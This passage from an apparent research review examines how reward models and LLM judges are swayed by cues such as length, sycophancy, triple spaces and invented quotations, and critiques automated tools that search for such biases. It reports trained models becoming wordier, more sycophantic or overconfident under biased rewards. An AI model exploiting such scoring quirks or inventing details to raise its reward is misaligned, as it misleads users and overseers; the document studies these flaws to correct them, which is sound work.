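The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight in w and adding up the results; b is a constant. Fein and colleagues subtract the average h for concise answers from the average h for padded ones, treat the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that direction from every h before scoring. This method reduced the biases for length and hedging and, in most of the models, for answer order, while average accuracy on the RewardBench2 test set fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It failed for sycophancy, where they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem.

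Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change w instead. Their program first learns to detect named attributes, such as length and confidence, from natural differences between responses and from deliberate rewrites. For each attribute it finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then edits the weights:

new w = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose h has two numbers, the first tracking length and the second quality, with w = (2, 1) and C = (1, 0). A long, poor response with h = (3, 1) scores 7, and a short, good one with h = (1, 3) scores 5. With λ = 1 the new weights are (0, 1), and the scores become 1 and 3. With λ = 0.5 they are (1, 1), and the responses tie at 4. In a real model the direction for length overlaps with the one for quality, so a strong edit also removes useful information. Liu and colleagues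 therefore limit how much an edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data.

For each new dataset, the program picks the attributes that most affect the scores, and it needs no data on which responses people preferred. Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Liu and colleagues compared editing with two methods that retrain the reward model. Editing beat both for all five models on the first two tests and for three of the five on JudgeBiasBench, and it had the highest average accuracy on all three tests.

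These gains partly reflect the design of the tests, because a reward model that penalises good style will do well on a test set where style favours the worse response. The 50.8% is also only about chance level. Better evidence comes from using the edited scores to train another model.

### From a biased score to a trained model

In theory, training makes an attribute more common whenever responses with it tend to score higher, as Shapira and colleagues' formula shows. Liu and colleagues tested this in practice by training two small language models with reinforcement learning, once with a biased reward model and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the results:

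| Model | Trained with | Average words | Wordiness | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | (before training) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original reward model | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Edited reward model | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | (before training) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original reward model | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Edited reward model | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

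This is good direct evidence that a scoring bias can pass into a trained model, because the reward models differed only in their final weights. The original reward model made both language models wordier and more sycophantic, and editing it prevented most or all of that change without lowering quality much. But the differences in sycophancy are small, and Claude Sonnet 5 may also be biased.

A bias in the score doesn't always have this effect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the Skywork reward models that penalise hedging. With the ordinary score, the trained model expressed no more confidence than before. Overconfidence appeared only when they tried to correct for length, using

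corrected score = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where a token is a word or part of a word. As they raised λ from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. They repeated each setting with four random seeds, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run.

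Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a shift from one bias to another, with the model sounding sure to raise its score once length no longer does. A simpler possible explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty rewards dropping them even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the harm, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

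Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses would not have revealed the problem, because training produces new responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure based only on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if it includes every response's true quality. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell the difference.

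One published correction adjusts scores for the overall relationship between score and length. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models. When they pooled responses to different prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and selection compare responses to the *same* prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models tended to give shorter responses higher scores after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

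## How can a program search for cues that nobody has listed?

Most of the tests described so far began with a cue that a researcher had thought of in advance. To find other cues, a program has to come up with its own. The usual approach is to have a language model make suggestions and then follow a loop like this:

1. The language model reads examples and proposes cues that might affect the decision.
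2. A rewriter adds each cue to some texts or removes it from others.
3. The program runs the model under test on both versions and measures the effect.
4. The results go back to the proposer, which drops cues that failed, narrows vague ones and suggests new ones.
5. The program tests the surviving cues again on held-out data.

Suppose the answers a judge scores highest tend to sound friendly, so the proposer suggests friendliness as a cue. If rewriting an answer to sound friendlier raises its score only when the new version also ends with a question, the next round can test closing questions separately.

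The last step matters because the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. If 100 cues have no real effect and each is measured with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the largest measured effect will typically be about 2.5 points.

Wang and colleagues' evolutionary search on reward models follows this loop. Three other programs follow parts of it but differ in where their hypotheses come from and how much evidence they require. SAIA starts from the images that a vision model scores highest, UNMASK from training examples without their labels, and BiasScope from an LLM judge's mistakes.

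### SAIA: an agent that tests its own conclusions

In computer vision the problem goes by the name of attribute-reliance detection. Li and colleagues built SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent) to find out what, besides the object itself, raises an image model's score. SAIA is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that runs experiments by writing short Python programs. Given a concept such as "teacher", it can:

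- get the model's score for any image
- fetch the 15 highest-scoring images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs
- generate a new image from a description
- edit an image, for example to change day to night
- ask another model what several images have in common

SAIA lists hypotheses about what the high-scoring images share, generates or edits images to test each one, and revises the list until it reaches a conclusion.

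SAIA then runs a self-evaluation. A separate copy of Claude receives the conclusion and writes 20 image descriptions that all include the concept. Ten also include the suspected attribute and should score high, while the other ten leave it out and should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under test scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the search ends. Otherwise, SAIA looks at the pictures and scores and begins another round of experiments.

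In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. The self-evaluation results didn't fit this conclusion well. The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA switched to the hypothesis that this interaction mattered. SAIA can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

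Li and colleagues used SAIA on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, and on a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for self-driving cars. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them. Li and colleagues then checked several of its conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute:

| Model and concept | Suspected cue | Generated images, with / without cue | Real photographs, with / without cue |
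|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

For teachers, the gap shrinks from 0.05 on generated images to 0.02 on real ones. Li and colleagues give only averages, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.02 gap could be due to chance. It is also doubtful that the classroom is an irrelevant cue, because a photograph of a teacher in a park may just show an adult in a park, and a person would look for a classroom too. Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide which dependencies are harmful. The crosswalk result is more worrying because a self-driving car needs to detect pedestrians wherever they are. But the real photographs are unedited, so they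 may differ in more than the crosswalk. People on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars.

The self-evaluation has a similar weakness. It compares two groups of different pictures instead of counterfactual pairs, and the image generator adds details the prompt didn't specify. For example, it almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". SAIA's earlier experiments can include edits of a single image, which are better evidence, but the decision to stop depends on the group comparison.

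Repeated rounds also give a wrong conclusion more chances to pass. If a wrong conclusion had a 5% chance of passing each round by luck, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent rounds. Testing the conclusion once on fresh images after the search had stopped would guard against this, and the check on real photographs partly does so. More rounds still seem to help overall, since on 130 models with planted cues, SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better after further rounds.

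### UNMASK: cues written as code

Two people could disagree about whether a picture shows an "educational setting". UNMASK, the program by Ravuru and Srivastava, avoids such disputes by writing every cue as a line of Python that returns true or false. For MNLI, the collection of labelled sentence pairs, GPT-4o read 5,000 pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns along with code to detect them. In simplified form, one of them was

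`len(second.split()) > 1.5 * len(first.split())`

which is true when the second sentence has more than one and a half times as many words as the first.

Code gives the same answer every time and takes very little compute to run. Language models are less reliable at finding patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava had three models look for ten simple patterns, the models agreed with the code 94%, 86% and 79% of the time, and did worst on patterns that combined two conditions.

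The code can still fail to match its description. Qwen3-32B reviews each line and GPT-4o rewrites those it rejects, but some mistakes get through. One pattern is named "contradictory absolutes", but its code only checks that exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". Another, for film reviews, is supposed to find "favorite" near a negation, but its code accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, including in "know" and "another". Anyone who reads the code can spot such errors.

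#### The statistical filter

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and 172 remained after UNMASK had removed duplicates and faulty code. UNMASK then brought in the labels, using 70% of the examples for discovery and holding out the other 30%. For every combination of pattern and label, it calculated an odds ratio. Suppose a pattern occurs in 60 of 500 contradictions and in 30 of 1,000 other pairs:

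odds ratio = (60/440) / (30/970) = 4.4

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the pattern and the label were unrelated. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and its p-value remains significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 516 combinations of 172 patterns and three labels. It must then pass again on the held-out examples. GPT-4o had also seen those examples, but not their labels, so it could not have chosen patterns to fit those labels.

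UNMASK selects ten patterns that don't overlap much from those that pass. It gives equal weight to how strongly a pattern is associated with the label, how often the two occur together, and how reliably the pattern predicts the label.

The choice of language model made only a modest difference at this stage. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b, eight of the ten selected patterns were similar, though the new list lacked two patterns that compared the sentences with each other.

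#### The counterfactual check

UNMASK's steps so far examine only the data. It then tests whether a classifier uses a pattern by having GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

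UNMASK concludes that a classifier relies on a pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. These are five of the ten MNLI patterns:

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Examples tested | Average fall for BERT | BERT relies on it? | RoBERTa relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
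| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 points | No | No |

The last pattern has the highest odds ratio of the ten and is the only one that failed for both classifiers. But its average effect on BERT was nearly as large as that of negation, which passed. The difference is that UNMASK had only 27 examples to test the last pattern on, and the p-value was 0.11. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They interpret the result as showing that the classifiers don't rely on the pattern, but for BERT it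 seems fairer to call the result undecided.

The check can also overstate how much the classifiers rely on a pattern. They may be unusually confident on the examples, which came from their own training data, so almost any rewrite could lower the probability. UNMASK has no neutral control edits to measure this. When several patterns occur in the same example, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, and the check attributes the combined effect to each pattern.

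A person who reviewed 50 accepted MNLI edits found that five also softened or narrowed the meaning, for instance by turning "never" into "rarely". A classifier is right to be less sure of a contradiction after such an edit. But rewriting alone can't explain all the results, because the same edits had little effect on RoBERTa for the three patterns that only BERT seemed to use.

#### What UNMASK found in reviews, comments and preferences

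The statistical filter selected ten patterns from each of two film review collections, SST-2 and IMDB. All were groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent", and the average odds ratio was about 5. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns had enough examples for the counterfactual check, and none passed. The average change was only 0.3 points for SST-2 and 0.7 points for IMDB.

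Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check works, since a sentiment classifier ought to use words of praise. But the check cannot distinguish relevant cues from irrelevant ones, and the classifier may have used the sentiment words that remained in each edited review. The check could miss an irrelevant cue for the same reason. If a model reacted to politeness, removing "please" might have little effect if "thank you" remained.

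The opposite problem appeared with CivilComments, the collection of comments labelled for toxicity. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The insults passed even though UNMASK tells GPT-4o not to propose relevant cues and can discard a pattern that occurs in over 90% of the examples with its label, on the assumption that such a pattern is part of what the label means.

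Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the discovery and held-out stages on RewardBench 2, with no reward model to test. The odds ratios therefore describe how preferred responses differ from rejected ones. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the highest odds ratio, 161, to apologetic refusals, but in their full list it belongs to a narrower pattern, a refusal phrase in response to a prompt about personal information. Apologetic words alone had an odds ratio of 25.5.

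They present these patterns as known biases of reward models, but the patterns don't show that reward models have those biases. In one part of the data, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. A reward model that favoured long answers would do badly on that part.

None of 95 candidates passed in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction-following. That part may contain no surface cues, or it may contain some that a line of code can't express. Tone and topic, for example, are hard to reduce to a list of words, so UNMASK could easily miss a model that favoured a confident tone.

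### BiasScope: mining a judge's mistakes

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, take their hypotheses from what LLM judges write when they make mistakes. Their program uses a second language model, the teacher (Qwen2.5-72B), and starts with seven known biases, including those for length, for cited authorities and for text that claims to be an improved draft. It then repeats these steps up to four times:

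1. For each of 2,985 pairs of responses in RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, the program picks a bias from the list at random. The teacher rewrites the worse response to appeal to that bias, keeping the final answer the same.
2. The judge chooses the better response and explains why.
3. Whenever the judge chooses wrongly, it has to justify its choice in more detail.
4. The teacher reads the justification, names and defines any bias that could explain the mistake, and merges biases that seem alike.
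5. The program tests each new bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. The teacher rewrites all the wrong responses to appeal to the bias. If the judge then makes more errors than on the original pairs, the bias joins the list.

A judge's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice, but this does little harm if the explanation is used only to suggest hypotheses. The extra justification in step 3 increased the number of biases found only from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

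Lai and colleagues ran the program on seven open models. The last column averages the error rate over all the biases that the program accepted:

| Judge | Biases accepted | Error rate on original JudgeBench | Average error rate with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3 8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
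| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The average increase was 6.9 points. Most of these judges were poor to begin with, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had the most biases, did barely better than chance on the original pairs.

#### A rule that accepts any increase

The acceptance rule, as Lai and colleagues state it, sets no minimum effect and requires no significance test. A rewrite that made no real difference would still raise the error rate by chance nearly half the time.

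In the detailed results for Qwen3 8B, the program accepted "moral licensing", in which ethical disclaimers seem to excuse harmful content, after the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, or two or three extra mistakes in 620 pairs. In later rounds, the error rate on the *unedited* pairs was also 37.1%. The program accepted "stereotype bias" after a rise of 0.8 points. The other 12 biases raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points, or about 24 extra mistakes, which is harder to attribute to chance. One of those 12, length bias, had been on the starting list.

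The average increase of 6.9 points is also somewhat inflated. Lai and colleagues calculated it on the same JudgeBench pairs they had used to accept the biases, so every bias in the average had already shown an increase on those pairs. A third set of pairs would have given a fairer estimate, and McNemar's test could have replaced the bare comparison of error rates.

The number of biases is hard to interpret, partly because it varies with the teacher model and the amount of data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the program accepted 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher but only 9 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. For Mistral 7B, a single round on another dataset produced 12 biases from a quarter of the data and 27 from all of it. The lists also contain near duplicates, such as "action bias", "actionable bias" and "actionability bias" for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The same list includes "algorithm misidentification bias",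 which is a mistake about computer science rather than a cue in a response.

The same list includes a preference for complex explanations and a preference for simple ones. A judge could have each preference on different questions, but a simpler explanation may be that the teacher's rewrites make wrong answers more convincing whichever bias they target. The teacher rewrites only the wrong response, and its instructions call for clarity, logical flow and persuasiveness. The tiny effect of "moral licensing" on Qwen3 8B suggests that rewriting alone doesn't always cause errors. One could measure how often it does by having the teacher rewrite the same responses with the same instructions but no bias to target.

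#### Changed answers and longer answers

Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. One is that the teacher sometimes corrects the wrong answer by accident, so the judge is right to prefer the corrected answer. They used GPT-OSS-120B to compare the final answers in each pair, which matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This increase of about 2 points can't account for the average rise of 6.9 points, though it is larger than the effects of the two weakest biases for Qwen3 8B.

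The other explanation is length. The teacher had instructions to keep the length about the same unless the bias called for a change, but its rewrites were still about 30% longer. Lai and colleagues cut them back to roughly the original length and tested two judges again, this time on RewardBench:

| Worse response | Llama 3.1 8B, error rate | Mistral 7B, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
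| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, cut to the original length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Rewritten only to be longer | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| The same, cut to the original length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

They conclude that length isn't the main cause, because the error rate after the cut was still 2.2 points above the original on average. But the cut removed around 90% of the increase, which is consistent with length causing most of it. Neither conclusion is secure, because cutting off the end of a response also damages it. Mistral's error rate fell below the original level for responses that were lengthened and then cut, presumably because the judge could detect that they were incomplete. Rewriting the responses again at the right length would have been a better control.

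#### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used the rewrites to build a harder test for judges. They took ten biases found in Qwen2.5 1.5B and made ten versions of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in all. They kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong with the two answers in either order. Human reviewers then removed 163 pairs in which the answers agreed, leaving 1,178. The rewritten responses were only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length is less of a concern.

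| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average error rate rose by 25.9 points. Lai and colleagues infer that a search on a small model can find biases that also affect much larger ones. That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because they kept only the pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong, which selected for hard questions as well as effective rewrites. Qwen3-32B failed on 22% of the rewritten pairs. If it would have failed on, say, 15% of the pairs without rewriting, most of JudgeBench-Pro could consist of questions that were already hard. Testing the five judges on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs would separate the two effects.

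## What has automated search found in reward models?

Wang and colleagues ran the full search loop on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model topped RewardBench 2's public ranking at the time, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that it scored 84.1 on that benchmark. Fein and colleagues tested the same model for known biases such as length and hedging.

A cue that raises a score isn't necessarily a fault, because accuracy and clarity should raise it too. Wang and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, in place of people, and counted an attribute A as a bias only if

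R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

R(A) is the average effect of attribute A on the reward model's score, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response with A. The search looks for attributes that raise the score but make the judge less likely to pick a response.

### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a reward model's preferences may depend on the topic.

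1. **Propose.** Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes. It sees the scores reversed, so the answers with the highest rewards appear to be the worst, and it has to say what the low-scoring answers have in common. This steers it towards attributes that look like flaws. Its instructions don't mention reward models, in case it just lists their well-known biases.
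2. **Test.** GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to existing answers, and the program measures R(A) and J(A) on a batch of 16 or 32 prompts.
3. **Select.** The program keeps the 16 most promising attributes.
4. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the program tests the survivors and the variations together on new prompts.
5. **Validate.** After five rounds of testing, ten finalists go through a stricter test on held-out prompts, with three rewriters.

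The selection step favors attributes that raise the score a lot but that the judge rarely prefers. Suppose flattery raises the score by 2.0 and the judge picks the flattering answer in 40% of pairs. For jargon the figures are 1.0 and 10%, and for padding they are 0.8 and 30%. Jargon ranks ahead of padding because it raises the score more and the judge picks it less often. Neither flattery nor jargon ranks ahead of the other, because flattery raises the score more but the judge picks jargon less often. Attributes that no other attribute beats on both counts form the Pareto frontier. The program keeps those first, then finds the frontier among the rest, and continues until it has 16 attributes.

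Before this step, it discards some of the attributes with the lowest R(A), but never more than 40% of them. An attribute that lowers the score can therefore remain if enough others lower it more.

Validation usually left zero to five attributes per topic. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and kept only the attributes that people would consider undesirable.

### The seventeen candidates

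The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues tested them again on new prompts, requiring support from at least two of the three rewriters. They doubled the middle of the three p-values and multiplied it by 17, the number of candidates. The result had to be below 0.01, which meant a middle p-value below about 0.0003.

Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. Each cell in the table gives the results with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as the rewriter, in that order.

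| Topic | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.29 / 1.24 / 1.10 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.08 |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | 2.16 / 1.47 / 1.54 | 0.36 / 0.39 / 0.26 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.84 / 0.95 / 0.57 | 0.12 / 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opening that claims objectivity "as an AI" | 1.16 / 1.33 / 1.32 | 0.36 / 0.41 / 0.40 |
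| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27 / 1.20 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 / 1.05 / 0.39 | 0.22 / 0.36 / 0.09 |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80 / 3.20 / 2.46 | 0.21 / 0.26 / 0.17 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.73 / 2.08 / −0.17 | 0.32 / 0.55 / 0.11 |
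| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 2.07 / 1.77 / 0.58 | 0.12 / 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | 1.87 / 1.57 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.57 / 0.21 |

The other seven failed for various reasons. Ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference either way. Using long paragraphs for TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini was the rewriter, but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok, so GPT-5 mini must have changed something else that raised the score. The search itself used only GPT-5 mini, and without the extra rewriters this would have looked like the strongest bias.

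Two of the ten successes are also weaker than they look, because only one of the three rewriters met both conditions. One is encouragement to gather evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the rewriter, the reward model favoured it, but the judge didn't disfavour it. With Grok, the judge disfavoured it, but the reward model didn't favour it. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites met both conditions. The attribute passed because Wang and colleagues applied the two-out-of-three rule to the reward model and the judge separately. The other attribute, the mistakes that get people caught, passed for the same reason. Requiring at least two rewriters to meet both conditions would leave eight biases.

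Many of the original answers were also very short, and the reward model may simply prefer any longer answer to a bare refusal. Wang and colleagues print nine randomly chosen examples for three of the attributes (the quotation, the mistakes and the mental health advice). In eight of them, the original does little more than decline to help or say that it can't verify something. One user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert, and the original answer is "I can't fulfill that request." The rewritten version goes on to explain that nervous behaviour and mismatched identification give people away, which is clearly worse because it undermines the refusal. Adding an unrelated, harmless sentence of the same length to the original answers would have tested whether the reward model was just favouring longer answers.

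To save money, Wang and colleagues also usually compared the rewritten answer with the original, so their estimates may contain the errors that double rewriting is meant to remove.

### From a typo to triple spaces

The most surprising bias began with an accident. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, so the proposer suggested typing errors as an attribute. The search then went through these steps:

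| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra space from one word to the next | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces instead of single ones | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model correctly penalized both typos and doubled words. The search kept them because the judge penalized them even more, which placed them close to the Pareto frontier. A search that discarded every attribute with a negative effect on the score would have abandoned this line of search in the first round.

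The program measured each step on a different small batch of prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 doesn't show that triple spaces have less effect than extra spacing in general. In the final test, triple spaces raised the score by between 1.00 and 1.27. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a gap of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% probability that a person would prefer the answer with triple spaces, but Claude preferred that answer in 2% of pairs.

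Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics. It was positive on 13 and negative on 7:

| Topic | Effect of triple spaces on the score |
|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Opinions on politics | +1.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
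| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect averages only about +0.07 over all 20 topics, so a search that mixed the topics together would probably have missed this bias, even though it is large on many of them.

The effect of lists on the reward model's score also depends on the topic. Across 512 varied prompts, lists changed the score by only 0.02 on average, but on 64 requests for how-to guides they raised it by 2.30. Bold type raised the score on both sets (by 0.39 and 1.04), while emojis lowered it (by 2.20 and 1.48). The higher scores for lists in how-to guides may not be a fault, because numbered steps make instructions easier to follow. Wang and colleagues used these formats to check their method against earlier work and did not report how the judge rated them.

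It is unclear whether triple spaces would cause trouble in practice. None of the sampled answers had them, and the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived implies that training can hardly increase an attribute that is almost absent at the start. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model may never learn some of these biases. Praise for vigilance has a smaller effect on the score, but it was already in 33% of the sampled answers about conspiracy theories, so training could increase it much more easily.

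### When the description is too narrow

One topic was questions about plausible events that never happened. On these questions, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with unsourced quotations. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll. The original answer says only that the assistant can't provide such information, and the rewritten one adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

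Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotations were one case of a broader pattern. They tested, in the same way, an attribute they had written by hand: specific invented details that are false but not obviously so. It raised the score by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

The search had therefore found a real bias but described it too narrowly. Someone who relied on that description might have trained the reward model to penalise unsourced quotations without reducing the extra score it gave to invented dates and names. Wang and colleagues recommend that people read the attributes and the pairs of answers at the end of a search, because it took a person to notice the wider pattern here.

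Even their broader description may be too narrow. Because the events never happened, any specific detail about them is false. The reward model may give higher scores for specific details in general, without distinguishing true ones from false ones. Adding true details to answers about real events would help separate these explanations. In either case, training on such a score could lead a language model to make things up when the right answer is "I don't know". Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain an earlier finding that training on human feedback makes models' answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

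### Is it worth searching in rounds?

A simpler approach would be to propose many attributes at once, test them all and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared this one-shot search with two searches that worked in rounds. All three proposed 320 attributes per topic:

| Search | Starting attributes | Variations of each survivor | Rounds of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 64 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 64 | 8 | 3 |
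| One-shot | 320 | None | 1 |

To compare the results, they added up the effects of the validated biases, with a penalty for near duplicates:

total = sum of R(A) × (1 − similarity to the most similar stronger bias)

If one bias raises the score by 2.0 and another by 1.5, and their descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. Wang and colleagues ranked the deep search best overall, followed by the medium and one-shot searches. They treat this ranking as tentative because they ran each search only once and only six topics produced any validated biases.

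Even if the ranking is right, the reason for it is uncertain. The deep search retests the attributes it keeps on new prompts in every round, which removes those that did well by luck. The one-shot search tests each attribute on a single batch of 32 prompts and sends the ten best to validation, so more of those ten are likely to have done well by luck. Some of the deep search's advantage may therefore come from retesting rather than from better ideas. The history of the triple spaces shows that variations can lead to new ideas, but it is only one case.

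### RewardExplainer: learning to propose better explanations

Wang and colleagues' program starts a new search for every topic. *RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, describes a language model trained to explain a reward model's scores directly. Given a prompt and two scored answers, it suggests features that might account for the difference in scores. It can explain new pairs without further training, but each reward model needs its own explainer.

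The training has two stages. In the first, the explainer learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. GPT-4o had no access to the reward model's internals, so its explanations are only plausible guesses.

The second stage uses the reward model's own scores to test the features that the explainer suggests, several for each of 4,000 pairs. A rewriter adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the suggested feature was answering directly before giving context. It passed the test because adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct answer from the start of the higher-scoring one lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

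The explainer then trains on features that passed and features that failed, using a method called direct preference optimisation:

loss = −log σ( β × [ ln(P(passed) / P₀(passed)) − ln(P(failed) / P₀(failed)) ] )

P is the probability that the explainer would now write a given set of features, P₀ is the probability before this stage, and β is 0.1. The formula has the same form as the loss for a reward model. Its value falls as the explainer becomes more likely to write the features that passed, relative to those that failed.

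#### How often the explanations pass

The researchers tried three explainers (Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B) on each of three reward models, using 300 new pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of suggested features that passed the two-way test. Ranges cover the three explainers. "Fixed list" is an earlier method that chooses from predefined attributes.

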